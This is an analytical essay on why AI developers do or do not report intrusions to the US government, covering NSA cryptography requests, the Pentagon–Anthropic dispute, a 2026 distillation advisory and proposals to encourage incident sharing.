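The government hardly needs a company's report to learn that AI developers are vulnerable. The RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to US national security, has a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its model weights. A company at level 3 should be able to keep out criminal gangs, but keeping out skilled government hackers takes level 4 or 5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from 4 December 2026 that both companies were at or just below level 3.

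Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, but Anthropic had already conceded the main point. In an August risk report, it described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who chain together previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer did better.

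Calls for oversight followed the newspaper story. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, wanted the government to give them classified threat assessments and expert help. Neither was responding to a company's report of a break-in, so a developer that had concealed a break-in would have faced the same calls.

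Still, politicians find it harder to ignore news that spies got in than a warning that they could. American pipeline operators had only voluntary federal guidelines on cybersecurity until May 2021, when criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline and the company shut down the main fuel line to the East Coast. Within three weeks, the Transportation Security Administration ordered operators of the most important pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. Colonial could hardly have kept the attack secret, since petrol stations were running out of fuel. But the new rules also applied to its competitors, which gives companies in an industry a reason to want each other to keep intrusions secret.

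### The NSA's request

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that both companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI centre about their unexpectedly fast progress in private talks that began in the summer. The companies hadn't broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

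The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report cited in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, adds that Google nearly stopped its own cryptography research in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei is less sure that all the companies complied.

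Reuters' sources say the agency is considering going further by requiring government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, demanding a first look at important code-breaking results, and limiting how far paying customers can use AI to find weaknesses. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The proposals would have drawbacks. AI companies employ many foreign experts, who might need exemptions or have to leave the most important work to Americans. One source said that some cryptographers from other countries could lose access to their own research if the government classified it. Another said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put China's models only 90 days behind. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic paused only one line of research.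 Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, called the plan "nationalising AI-enabled encryption research" and predicted that foreign companies would do the work instead.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They announced safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They didn't mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Citing her looks like a polite disagreement with the NSA. The companies declined to publish the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't check how prompt the reports were.

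OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more comfortable with the arrangement. He said on a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how companies did such work and who saw the results. The government was friendly in public too. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that the NSA credited leading AI companies with disclosing the discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House shared the companies' statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between them essential.

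This is the best evidence that reporting to the government can reduce a company's freedom. But the companies were reporting what their models could do, and no intrusion had occurred. The NSA would probably have worried about models that can undermine encryption even if the companies had perfect security.

The companies' security did matter, though, because intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, according to VandeHei. A developer that reported a break-in now would confirm that fear and could expect a much stricter response than OpenAI would have received in 2023.

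It's also unclear how much freedom the companies would have kept by saying nothing. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The agency might have found the code-breaking abilities itself a few months later. Because these interventions are secret, outsiders can't count how many began with information a company volunteered.

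The NSA has had a similar dispute with cryptographers. In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device, which brought it to the government's attention. The government ordered him to keep the device secret under a law that lets it suppress inventions it considers dangerous. It withdrew the order within about two months, after public protest. In 1981, a panel recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Davida, who was on the panel, disagreed with the recommendation.

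### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which people who worry about government control also cite, began with a contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of defence work, or to force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as indispensable, but the Pentagon went on to label the company a supply-chain risk.

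Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

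The Pentagon wasn't punishing Anthropic for reporting anything, so the case provides little direct evidence of what happens to companies that do. But one of the two laws defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. A model that a foreign agent had tampered with would fit this definition far better than a model whose American owner disagrees with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons. A developer with military customers that discovers a spy among its staff might therefore reasonably worry about how an honest report would affect its contracts, although letting soldiers rely on a tampered model would be much worse than losing them.

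Anthropic's behaviour suggests that a company can distrust the government and still talk to it. Anthropic spent much of 2026 fighting the Defense Department in court, but it told the NSA, which is part of that department, about the weaknesses in encryption.

### Would the state take over?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose memo on security unsettled OpenAI's executives in 2023, made the best-known argument that the state will step in. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicts that AI will surpass humans and decide which country is strongest, so foreign governments will go to great lengths to steal it. Keeping them out would take isolated data centres, strict vetting of staff and detailed knowledge of how foreign spies work, and Aschenbrenner doesn't think a private company can manage this without the government. He wrote that "no startup can handle superintelligence" and expected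 some kind of government AI project by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner didn't think government control had to mean nationalisation. The companies might become like defence contractors, and might join willingly. If he is right that the government will eventually get involved, a developer that hides a break-in only delays that involvement. But a year's delay could matter a great deal to a company that hopes to build such a system first.

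A company that needs the government's help doesn't necessarily come under its control. Banks and telephone companies hold a lot that foreign spies want, and they get help from the FBI and the NSA while remaining private, though heavily regulated. The government also isn't always a safer custodian. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and North Korean and Russian hackers used one of them in attacks that spread around the world.

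The law also makes a complete takeover difficult. People usually cite the Defense Production Act of 1950 as the basis for one. It lets the president demand information from industry and make companies put government orders ahead of other customers', but a section that allowed the government to requisition property lapsed in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Congress could pass a new law for AI, but a company deciding whether to call the FBI has little reason to expect one immediately.

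The government has used the Act in AI mainly to demand reports. In October 2023, President Biden invoked it in an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to tell the government who held the weights and how the developers protected them from theft. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A company that dislikes government control might well have preferred that order to the NSA's current proposals, since the order only required companies to provide information.

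Smaller controls are much easier to impose. The government can restrict exports, exclude a supplier, attach security conditions to a contract or simply ask, as the NSA did. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, called such measures "soft nationalization" in 2024. The company keeps its owners and executives, but officials decide more and more of what it does. This is a more realistic worry than a forcible takeover, and it can happen without any public decision that critics could challenge.

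### Reports that brought few or no restrictions

Many companies have reported foreign hackers without any obvious loss of independence. Google announced in January 2010 that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property, and the Washington Post reported that the company was turning to the NSA for help. In December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that state hackers had stolen the programs it used to test its customers' defences. That theft is fairly similar to a theft of model weights, because the hackers could have used the programs to attack other people. FireEye called in the FBI and published more than 300 countermeasures. Its own investigation then uncovered the Russian campaign against SolarWinds.

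| Report | What the government did | New restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2010: stolen intellectual property | The NSA reportedly helped | None known |
| FireEye, 2020: stolen hacking tools | The FBI investigated | None aimed at FireEye; after SolarWinds, security rules for companies selling software to the government |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021: ransomware | The Justice Department recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom | Compulsory rules for major pipelines |
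| Anthropic, 2025: espionage using Claude | Congress held a hearing | None known |
| OpenAI, 2026: hidden recorder | The FBI arrested an employee | None known |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 2026: weaknesses in encryption | The NSA urged everyone to upgrade | A pause in research at the NSA's request; more under consideration |

In the Colonial and encryption cases, the danger extended far beyond the company that made the report. Drivers couldn't buy fuel, and banks and governments depend on encryption. When a company had mainly lost its own secrets, officials treated it as a victim. The theft of a frontier model could resemble either kind of case, because the weights are a trade secret but whoever has them can also use the model for hacking. FireEye's experience is encouraging, though its tools were much less powerful than a 2026 model.

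The table covers only public cases. It would omit secret reports that led to secret restrictions, as well as those that led to private help from the FBI.

The Trump administration has also said repeatedly that it doesn't want to regulate AI heavily. In September 2026, after AI agents had carried out a series of hacks, the president and other officials were still pushing for fewer rules, mainly because they feared losing to China (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). On 1 October, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, warned against overregulating AI and urged the government and industry to work more closely together (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

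A company worried about government control would be unwise to treat this as a promise. Cairncross was arguing against overregulation, and an unwritten request from an intelligence agency isn't regulation in the usual sense. Anthropic's cryptography research went on hold the same month. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that even in August, the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures and lawmakers were complaining about an "ad-hoc" strategy. With written rules, a company would at least know what to expect after a report.

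### What if the government finds out later?

A company that hides a theft to stay independent risks the government finding out, as happened to the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011. DigiNotar issued digital certificates, which web browsers use to check that a site that appears to be Google really is Google. In July, it discovered that an intruder had created false certificates. It cancelled the ones it found but missed at least one, and it didn't tell the public.

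In late August an internet user in Iran noticed a false Google certificate. Someone had apparently used it to spy on about 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. A hacker claimed responsibility and said he was an Iranian acting alone, but nobody has publicly proved who he was or whether he worked for a government. On 3 September the Dutch government, which used DigiNotar's certificates for its own websites, took over the company's operations. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of the month.

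The break-in might have ruined DigiNotar anyway, because a certificate company depends entirely on trust. But if the company had warned browser makers in July, they could have blocked its certificates weeks earlier, and the government would have had less reason to distrust its managers. An AI developer that hid the theft of its weights would similarly leave other organisations unprepared for attacks using the stolen model.

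Suppose a company cares only about avoiding government control. Let r be the chance that the government imposes control after a report, h the chance that it does so after discovering a cover-up, and q the chance that it discovers one. Reporting is the safer choice if

r < qh

For a modest break-in, r might be 5 percent and h 40 percent, so the company should report if the chance of discovery is above 12.5 percent. If someone stole the company's best model, the government might well step in either way. With r at 50 percent and h at 80 percent, the chance of discovery would have to be above 62.5 percent for the company to report. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that fear of government control gives a company little reason to hide a small break-in and much more reason to hide a disastrous one, which the government most needs to hear about.

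The company can't estimate q well. The NSA listens to foreign governments and might notice a stolen model in use. The company will also have to keep the secret for years while staff regularly leave for its competitors.

### Has any company admitted to this fear?

No frontier developer has publicly said that fear of government control kept it from reporting an intrusion. OpenAI's executives reportedly gave other reasons for their silence in 2023, so the idea that they feared government control is an inference.

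The inference doesn't fit OpenAI in 2023 very well. That May, about a month after telling staff about the break-in, Altman proposed to the Senate a new federal agency that would license the most powerful models and could revoke the licences. A company very afraid of government control would be unlikely to propose that. Altman's critics would reply that he wanted to shape the rules while OpenAI still looked competent, and he didn't tell the senators about the break-in. But embarrassment explains that omission at least as well.

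Aschenbrenner told Dwarkesh Patel that someone in human resources at OpenAI had called his worries about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. If his account is accurate, some people at OpenAI disliked discussing foreign spies at all. That could discourage a call to the FBI even if no one had thought about nationalisation.

Companies have publicly objected to particular restrictions. Anthropic went to court over the Pentagon's label, and both companies argued against slowing cryptography research. Reuters' sources say some researchers are frustrated by the pause. A few may understandably hesitate to tell the government about their next discovery, but nobody has reported that this has happened.

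A company that hid a break-in to avoid government interference would invite that interference by admitting its motive, so a company's silence is only weak evidence that it had no such motive. Better evidence would have to come from internal emails released in a lawsuit, or from a former security chief who wanted to call the FBI and was told why the company wouldn't.

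## What does government give back?

Companies would have less reason to fear making a report if they could count on getting something useful for it. Reciprocity means that the government returns information or help that a company can use and did not already have. Four tests help to separate it from a polite thank-you:

- Was the information new to the company?
- Was it specific enough to pick out an attacker, an account or a method?
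- Did it arrive in time to change what the company did?
- Could the people who received it use it?

The decryption keys that the FBI offered to Hive's ransomware victims passed all four tests. But a warning can pass three and still achieve nothing. In September 2015, an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee to say that Russian hackers were in its network. The switchboard transferred the agent to the help desk, where a contractor wasn't sure the caller was really from the FBI, and the hackers stayed in the network for months.

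### A promise in April

The best-documented exchange between AI developers and the government concerns the copying of AI models. OpenAI sent its memo on DeepSeek to a House committee on 12 February 2026, and Google and Anthropic published their own findings that month. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists the memorandum's four commitments: to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate with one another, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the commitment to share information covered "the tactics employed and actors involved".

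Kratsios didn't name any companies in the memorandum, as Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* points out. But on 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies that Anthropic had accused in February. It also reportedly sent a formal message to Beijing. A company can't apply that sort of pressure itself, so this counts as help, although it gave Anthropic no new information.

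A second promise followed on 5 June. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the NSA and several departments 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" shared threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, and technical support like that given to defence contractors, but an agency could sign one that included none of these. The list is sensible, and help with vetting might have been useful to OpenAI, which found the recorder in its conference room three days before the deadline.

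Trump also ordered national-security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. Agencies can make exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include sharing threat intelligence, so an agency could keep exchanging warnings with a company it was otherwise cutting off.

### The advisory of 8 September

The NSA, CISA and FBI published the first detailed result, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), 208 days after OpenAI's memo and 138 days after Kratsios's promise. The agencies accused six companies of copying American models since at least late 2024. The details about Z.AI in the table come partly from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

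| Company | Period | American models | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Training Kimi K3 and K2 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Better programming and customer-service dialogue |
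| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Several Claude and Gemini models, and Claude Code | Better reasoning and programming in M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 9 versions of Claude and GPT | Better programming and agents in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Better step-by-step reasoning |

This is much more specific than a typical government warning, but parts of it can't be right as written. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek can't have copied either by the middle of that year. Most of the twelve models also came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, so DeepSeek could only have used them for its later updates to R1 and V3.

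The agencies' list for Moonshot also has mistakes. It includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and "Nano Banana," which is a nickname for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to use, so Moonshot didn't need fake accounts to learn from it. These mistakes don't undermine the main accusation. But Google would have spotted the duplicate at once, so the agencies probably combined several sources without asking every developer to check the result.

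The agencies judged that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This accusation is tentative and modest. Anthropic had published its claims about three of these companies in February, so it would be surprising if Beijing did not know of the practice by September. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction.

The agencies were bolder about how much the copying matters, calling it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale only shows how much effort the copiers made. It doesn't show how much they would have achieved without copying. The agencies' total, "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", is also vaguer than the counts Anthropic had already published.

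### What could no developer have seen alone?

The developers had already publicly accused four of the six companies. StepFun and Z.AI were new, though Anthropic named Z.AI two days later under its other name, Zhipu. The agencies also dated Alibaba's copying to late 2025, several months before the campaign that Anthropic reported to two senators. Anthropic had either missed an earlier campaign or kept quiet about it.

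The most valuable parts of the advisory connect evidence from several companies. OpenAI can't tell from its own logs that DeepSeek is also questioning Claude, Gemini and Grok. The Frontier Model Forum could help with some of this, but Grok's developer wasn't part of its sharing arrangement in June. The agencies also described software that automatically sends requests by another route when a developer blocks the first one, and that developer sees only that the requests have stopped.

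Other details concern the Chinese companies' internal practices. StepFun spread the work across pools of employee accounts, according to SecureWorld's summary. MiniMax used Claude Code for software development and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies also wrote that copiers had "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect developers' countermeasures.

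The MiniMax detail is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic could have worked out a good deal of it and told the agencies. Anthropic could read what MiniMax typed into Claude Code, and a company's source code often contains its name. The attempted trick would also be in Anthropic's logs, though Anthropic might not have known how MiniMax's engineers used the tool day to day. The copiers' quality checks are more likely to be something only an intelligence agency could know, because that software runs on the copiers' own computers.

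At least one detail the agencies reported had originally come from a developer. According to SecureWorld, the agencies said that MiniMax had redirected its copying to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic had published this in February.

The agencies didn't disclose which findings came from companies, intercepted messages or other sources. They have good reason, since StepFun would stop sending internal messages if it learned that the NSA was reading them. But without that information, outsiders can't tell how far the advisory independently confirms the companies' claims. SecureWorld reports that the agencies cited industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts, so the confirmation is at least partly circular. Anthropic and OpenAI can judge this better, because each can compare the advisory with what it told the government.

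### Could the companies use the advice?

The agencies advised developers to watch for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. They also called for developers, cloud companies and resellers to share intelligence so that they could recognise campaigns spread across several of them.

Developers were already looking for suspicious accounts and sharing some information. The agencies may have helped by listing more patterns to look for, but they mostly left the work of sharing to developers. As SecureWorld points out, the agencies didn't specify who should organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would have.

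The advice on altering answers is more unusual. A developer might give a suspected copier shallower reasoning, or a different correct solution, without telling the customer. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that an innocent customer could get worse answers and never know. This could happen often. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, including 25,000 that belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90 percent of the copiers but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 22,500 copiers and about 49,900 innocent accounts, so more than two-thirds of the customers getting worse answers would be innocent.

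This defence is also less promising because the copiers run quality checks to catch such countermeasures. The best argument for it is that a copier that suspects bad answers, even wrongly, has to check more of what it collects. Publishing the advice might therefore do some good, though it also gives honest customers a reason to wonder about the answers they receive.

Most of the information came late. Four of the six entries in the table describe copying that had ended at least several months earlier, and DeepSeek's had ended more than a year earlier. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba, all of them after Kratsios's promise and before the advisory. The entries on Moonshot and Z.AI were more recent, but Defense One reported that Kratsios had already publicly accused Moonshot of copying Fable in July.

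However, a public advisory is the slowest and least detailed way the agencies could have shared information. They marked this one TLP:CLEAR, the label for documents that anyone may pass on. The copiers could read it too, so a list of their current accounts would not belong in it. If the agencies gave Anthropic such a list in May, they kept the April promise well and published the advisory for everyone else.

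### China's reply

On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusations and accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies disclose in their own research reports that they distil Chinese models. The full statement, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), also called American developers' geographic restrictions unfair, and the ministry said it suspected the agencies of endorsing them. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, but offered to discuss the matter in the AI talks that the two presidents had agreed to hold.

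The complaint about double standards is weaker than it sounds. Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their models, so an American company can learn from them without creating 25,000 fake accounts. The ministry didn't address the fake accounts. Its position is also awkward. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* makes the same point about an earlier statement on Moonshot, in which the ministry denied that Chinese companies had copied American models but also argued that everybody does it.

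The ministry had a better point when it complained that security agencies were tying particular companies' interests to national security. The agencies were defending the terms of use of a few very valuable businesses. They might answer that copied models end up in military systems, but they would be more convincing if they published evidence from other sources.

### Arrests and tips

OpenAI got help much faster when it called the FBI about the hidden recorder. The call led to an arrest within nine days, and later to evidence from a computer that the company couldn't have searched. This help passes all four tests. It is also the kind of help the FBI is best at, because the suspect lived in California. The bureau can't arrest a reseller in Shenzhen, so a developer that reports fake accounts shouldn't expect the same help.

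A tip about an attacker can be more useful than an arrest, but agencies aren't always willing to share what they know. In January 2020 Microsoft fixed a serious Windows flaw that the NSA had found and reported to it. The NSA had kept an earlier Windows flaw secret for years so it could use it for spying, and warned Microsoft only after losing control of the hacking tool that exploited it. AI companies could face the same conflict between intelligence gathering and warning the target. An agency watching a Chinese laboratory may prefer to keep watching, even if a warning would help Anthropic stop the copying.

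Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, expects information about how hostile groups seek dangerous AI capabilities to stay mostly out of developers' reach, behind "highly classified walls" (*Before the Next Mythos Moment*, 2026). The problem is worst in biology. Companies and agencies have established channels for sharing unclassified information about hackers, but Hersman finds no established equivalent for biological threats. A developer that notices a suspicious virologist among its users may have nobody to ask whether the government already knows of that person.

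The government sometimes helps a company while also giving it orders. On 12 June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models because of a way around their safeguards, which the company considered narrow. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security, and the company restored access on 30 June. The work may have been useful, but a company that has lost two products for eighteen days is unlikely to see it as a favour. Hersman wrote two weeks later that trust between the government and AI companies was "running low".

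### The secret framework of August

In early August the White House finished a framework for examining advanced models before their release, but refused to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies that volunteer will give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and that the framework is supposed to set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk during that access. The tests of a model's hacking ability and the threshold that determines which models need examining are both classified, though officials can share the threshold with developers "as appropriate".

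These appear to be the secret safety measures that Tucker reported on 5 August. Based on public information, they mostly help the government learn about companies' models, and the rules on insider risk protect companies from the government's staff. That protection is useful, but it doesn't give companies information about attackers. Companies might also get the results of the classified tests, which would be new to them and probably useful.

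Officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep it private "baffling", according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry that companies that weren't invited won't volunteer for something they know so little about. They would also miss any benefits the invited companies receive.

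The executive order behind the framework includes a plan for a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity, which could give information back to developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the clearinghouse could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure if its intelligence is "timely" and "actionable". AI developers would also need intelligence that meets both conditions.

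### Does private sharing run both ways?

The public record contains more promises than confirmed help.

| What the government offered | Kind of return | What companies are known to have received |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4, April 2026 | Promise | A commitment to share tactics and names |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Promise | A list of help that partnerships may include |
| Joint advisory, September 2026 | Public product | Names, methods and advice, partly known already |
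| Recorder investigation, autumn 2026 | Confirmed private help | An arrest and evidence from the suspect's computer |
| Security work on Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | Reported private help | Help with safeguards, after a forced withdrawal |
| August framework | Secret | Possibly thresholds and test results |

Private help from government is hard to count because both sides have reasons to hide it. A company that publicly thanked the NSA for a tip would alert the attacker that the NSA was listening. The disclosure might also worry customers abroad, who may not want their chatbot's maker to work closely with a U.S. spy agency.

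Company staff have spoken publicly mostly about the information they send to government. At the start of its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it hopes its findings will help governments, but it doesn't mention there whether the authorities sent anything back. Logan Graham asked Congress for better channels, and a year later Brianna Rosen called for classified threat assessments. Both requests suggest that developers were getting too little information from government.

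Agency officials have said they intend to share information. Kratsios promised to do so, and the three agencies wrote in September that fighting distillation required effective information-sharing among government, industry and allies. The House bill on distillation provides a channel for companies to send information to the government, and Just Security writes that it will "presumably" carry information the other way as well. The bill would also require the government to report what assistance it gives developers, which would be better evidence of what they get back than anything published so far.

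Part of the trouble may be that no agency is clearly responsible for replying. Much of the industry would like to deal with the Commerce Department's AI centre, which has technical experts and existing agreements with the big developers. But the White House told the centre to step back and kept it out of meetings with other agencies, according to Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. The centre had roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million a year. Some officials preferred the NSA, which knows far more about foreign spies, but others feared that its secrecy rules would get in the way. A developer could therefore learn little from either agency, because the centre it trusts can't get the intelligence and the NSA can't easily share it.

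### Why do developers hire former spies?

Developers have also been hiring people who used to work in government. An FBI veteran runs OpenAI's corporate security, and a former NSA director sits on its board. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has also recruited from the CIA. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and the former senator Roy Blunt.

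One explanation is that official channels are so weak that companies have to hire people for their personal contacts. A former FBI official knows which office handles a case and can tell whether a caller really is an agent, which would have helped the Democratic National Committee in 2015. Former colleagues may also answer that person's calls faster. They can't lawfully pass on classified information as a favour, though, so contacts are most useful for getting an official answer sooner.

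Given the jobs involved, a simpler explanation is that companies hire former officials for their expertise. Monitoring employees for signs of espionage takes skills that few software companies have, however much intelligence the government shares. Banks have exchanged threat information with the authorities for decades and still hire former agents. These hires can also make official channels work better, because a company needs people with security clearances to receive a classified briefing. The government can often clear a recent official faster than an engineer who has never held a clearance.

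So the known hires mainly supplement the official channels, although some board and council members may be there to make up for weaknesses in those channels. Personal contacts are a poor substitute for official channels because they favour the richest developers. Hugging Face had an intruder in its systems in July 2026 and didn't know who it was. A company in that position needs a useful answer from the FBI even if none of its staff have worked there.

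## What would make companies report more?

Better government responses to reports would give companies one more reason to report, but a company that fears a lawsuit, a fine or a request to stop its research would still hesitate. Each of the main proposals for increasing reporting would remove only one or two of these fears.

### Who has proposed what

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal law requiring developers to report critical safety incidents, including unauthorised access to sensitive weights. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, model hosts, businesses that offer models and even users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI cites its own models' break-in at Hugging Face as a reason.

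Minimum standards could make a break-in easier to admit, because a company that had met them could say so. They would also give regulators a basis for faulting a company that hadn't.

OpenAI would be one of the companies filing the reports. It also sells security tools, so it could gain from rules that make other organisations spend more on security. According to its *Daybreak* page, it is offering defenders $1 billion in credits to use those tools. In June it asked Congress to override state laws on the same risks.

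CNAS doesn't sell AI, but its June report on copying received funding from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. CNAS says it keeps full editorial control. Rebecca Hersman, who proposed an "AI Threat Fusion Center" in July, works at GovAI, a research organisation, and used to run the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction. Hersman would start the centre with biological threats, a subject close to that earlier job.

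| Proposal | Who would report what | To whom | With what protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Developers: critical safety incidents involving deployed models, including access to sensitive weights | Not specified | Legal certainty for sharing threat intelligence, but no "blanket safe harbors" from liability |
| CNAS, June 2026 | Developers, cloud companies and token mixers: signs of copying, such as account details, network origins and hashed prompts | One another, through an industry forum | Official guidance on antitrust and customer-privacy law |
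| Hersman, July 2026 | Developers: suspicious users, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about models' abilities, evidence of foreign targeting | A new centre run jointly with government | No use for punitive regulation or law enforcement; less liability for companies acting in good faith |

### Protecting the act of sharing

Congress has already tried liability protection through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shielded companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack if they first removed personal details unrelated to the attack. Companies could also send this material to the government without waiving legal privilege, and regulators couldn't base enforcement on it. Congress let the Act lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it only for short periods, which makes it hard for company lawyers to rely on.

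This kind of law removes the fear that sharing is itself illegal. It doesn't stop customers or shareholders from suing over the break-in, and it does nothing about bad publicity.

It is also a poor fit for the copying of models, so CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue separate guidance on copying. The protection wouldn't cover personal information about legitimate users, or commercial secrets unrelated to the threat. Guidance would be quicker than a new law but weaker. CNAS concedes that the guidance could only clarify the existing exceptions in the Stored Communications Act, and a promise from two agencies wouldn't stop a banned reseller from bringing an antitrust case.

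Hersman identifies another deterrent, which matters most in biology and nuclear physics. Export-control and nonproliferation laws restrict who may receive information that could help someone build a weapon. A developer that discovers its model can provide such help might break the law by telling the wrong person, so saying nothing is safer. Hersman thinks Congress may have to change the rules before companies can share these findings freely.

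### How pilots report their mistakes

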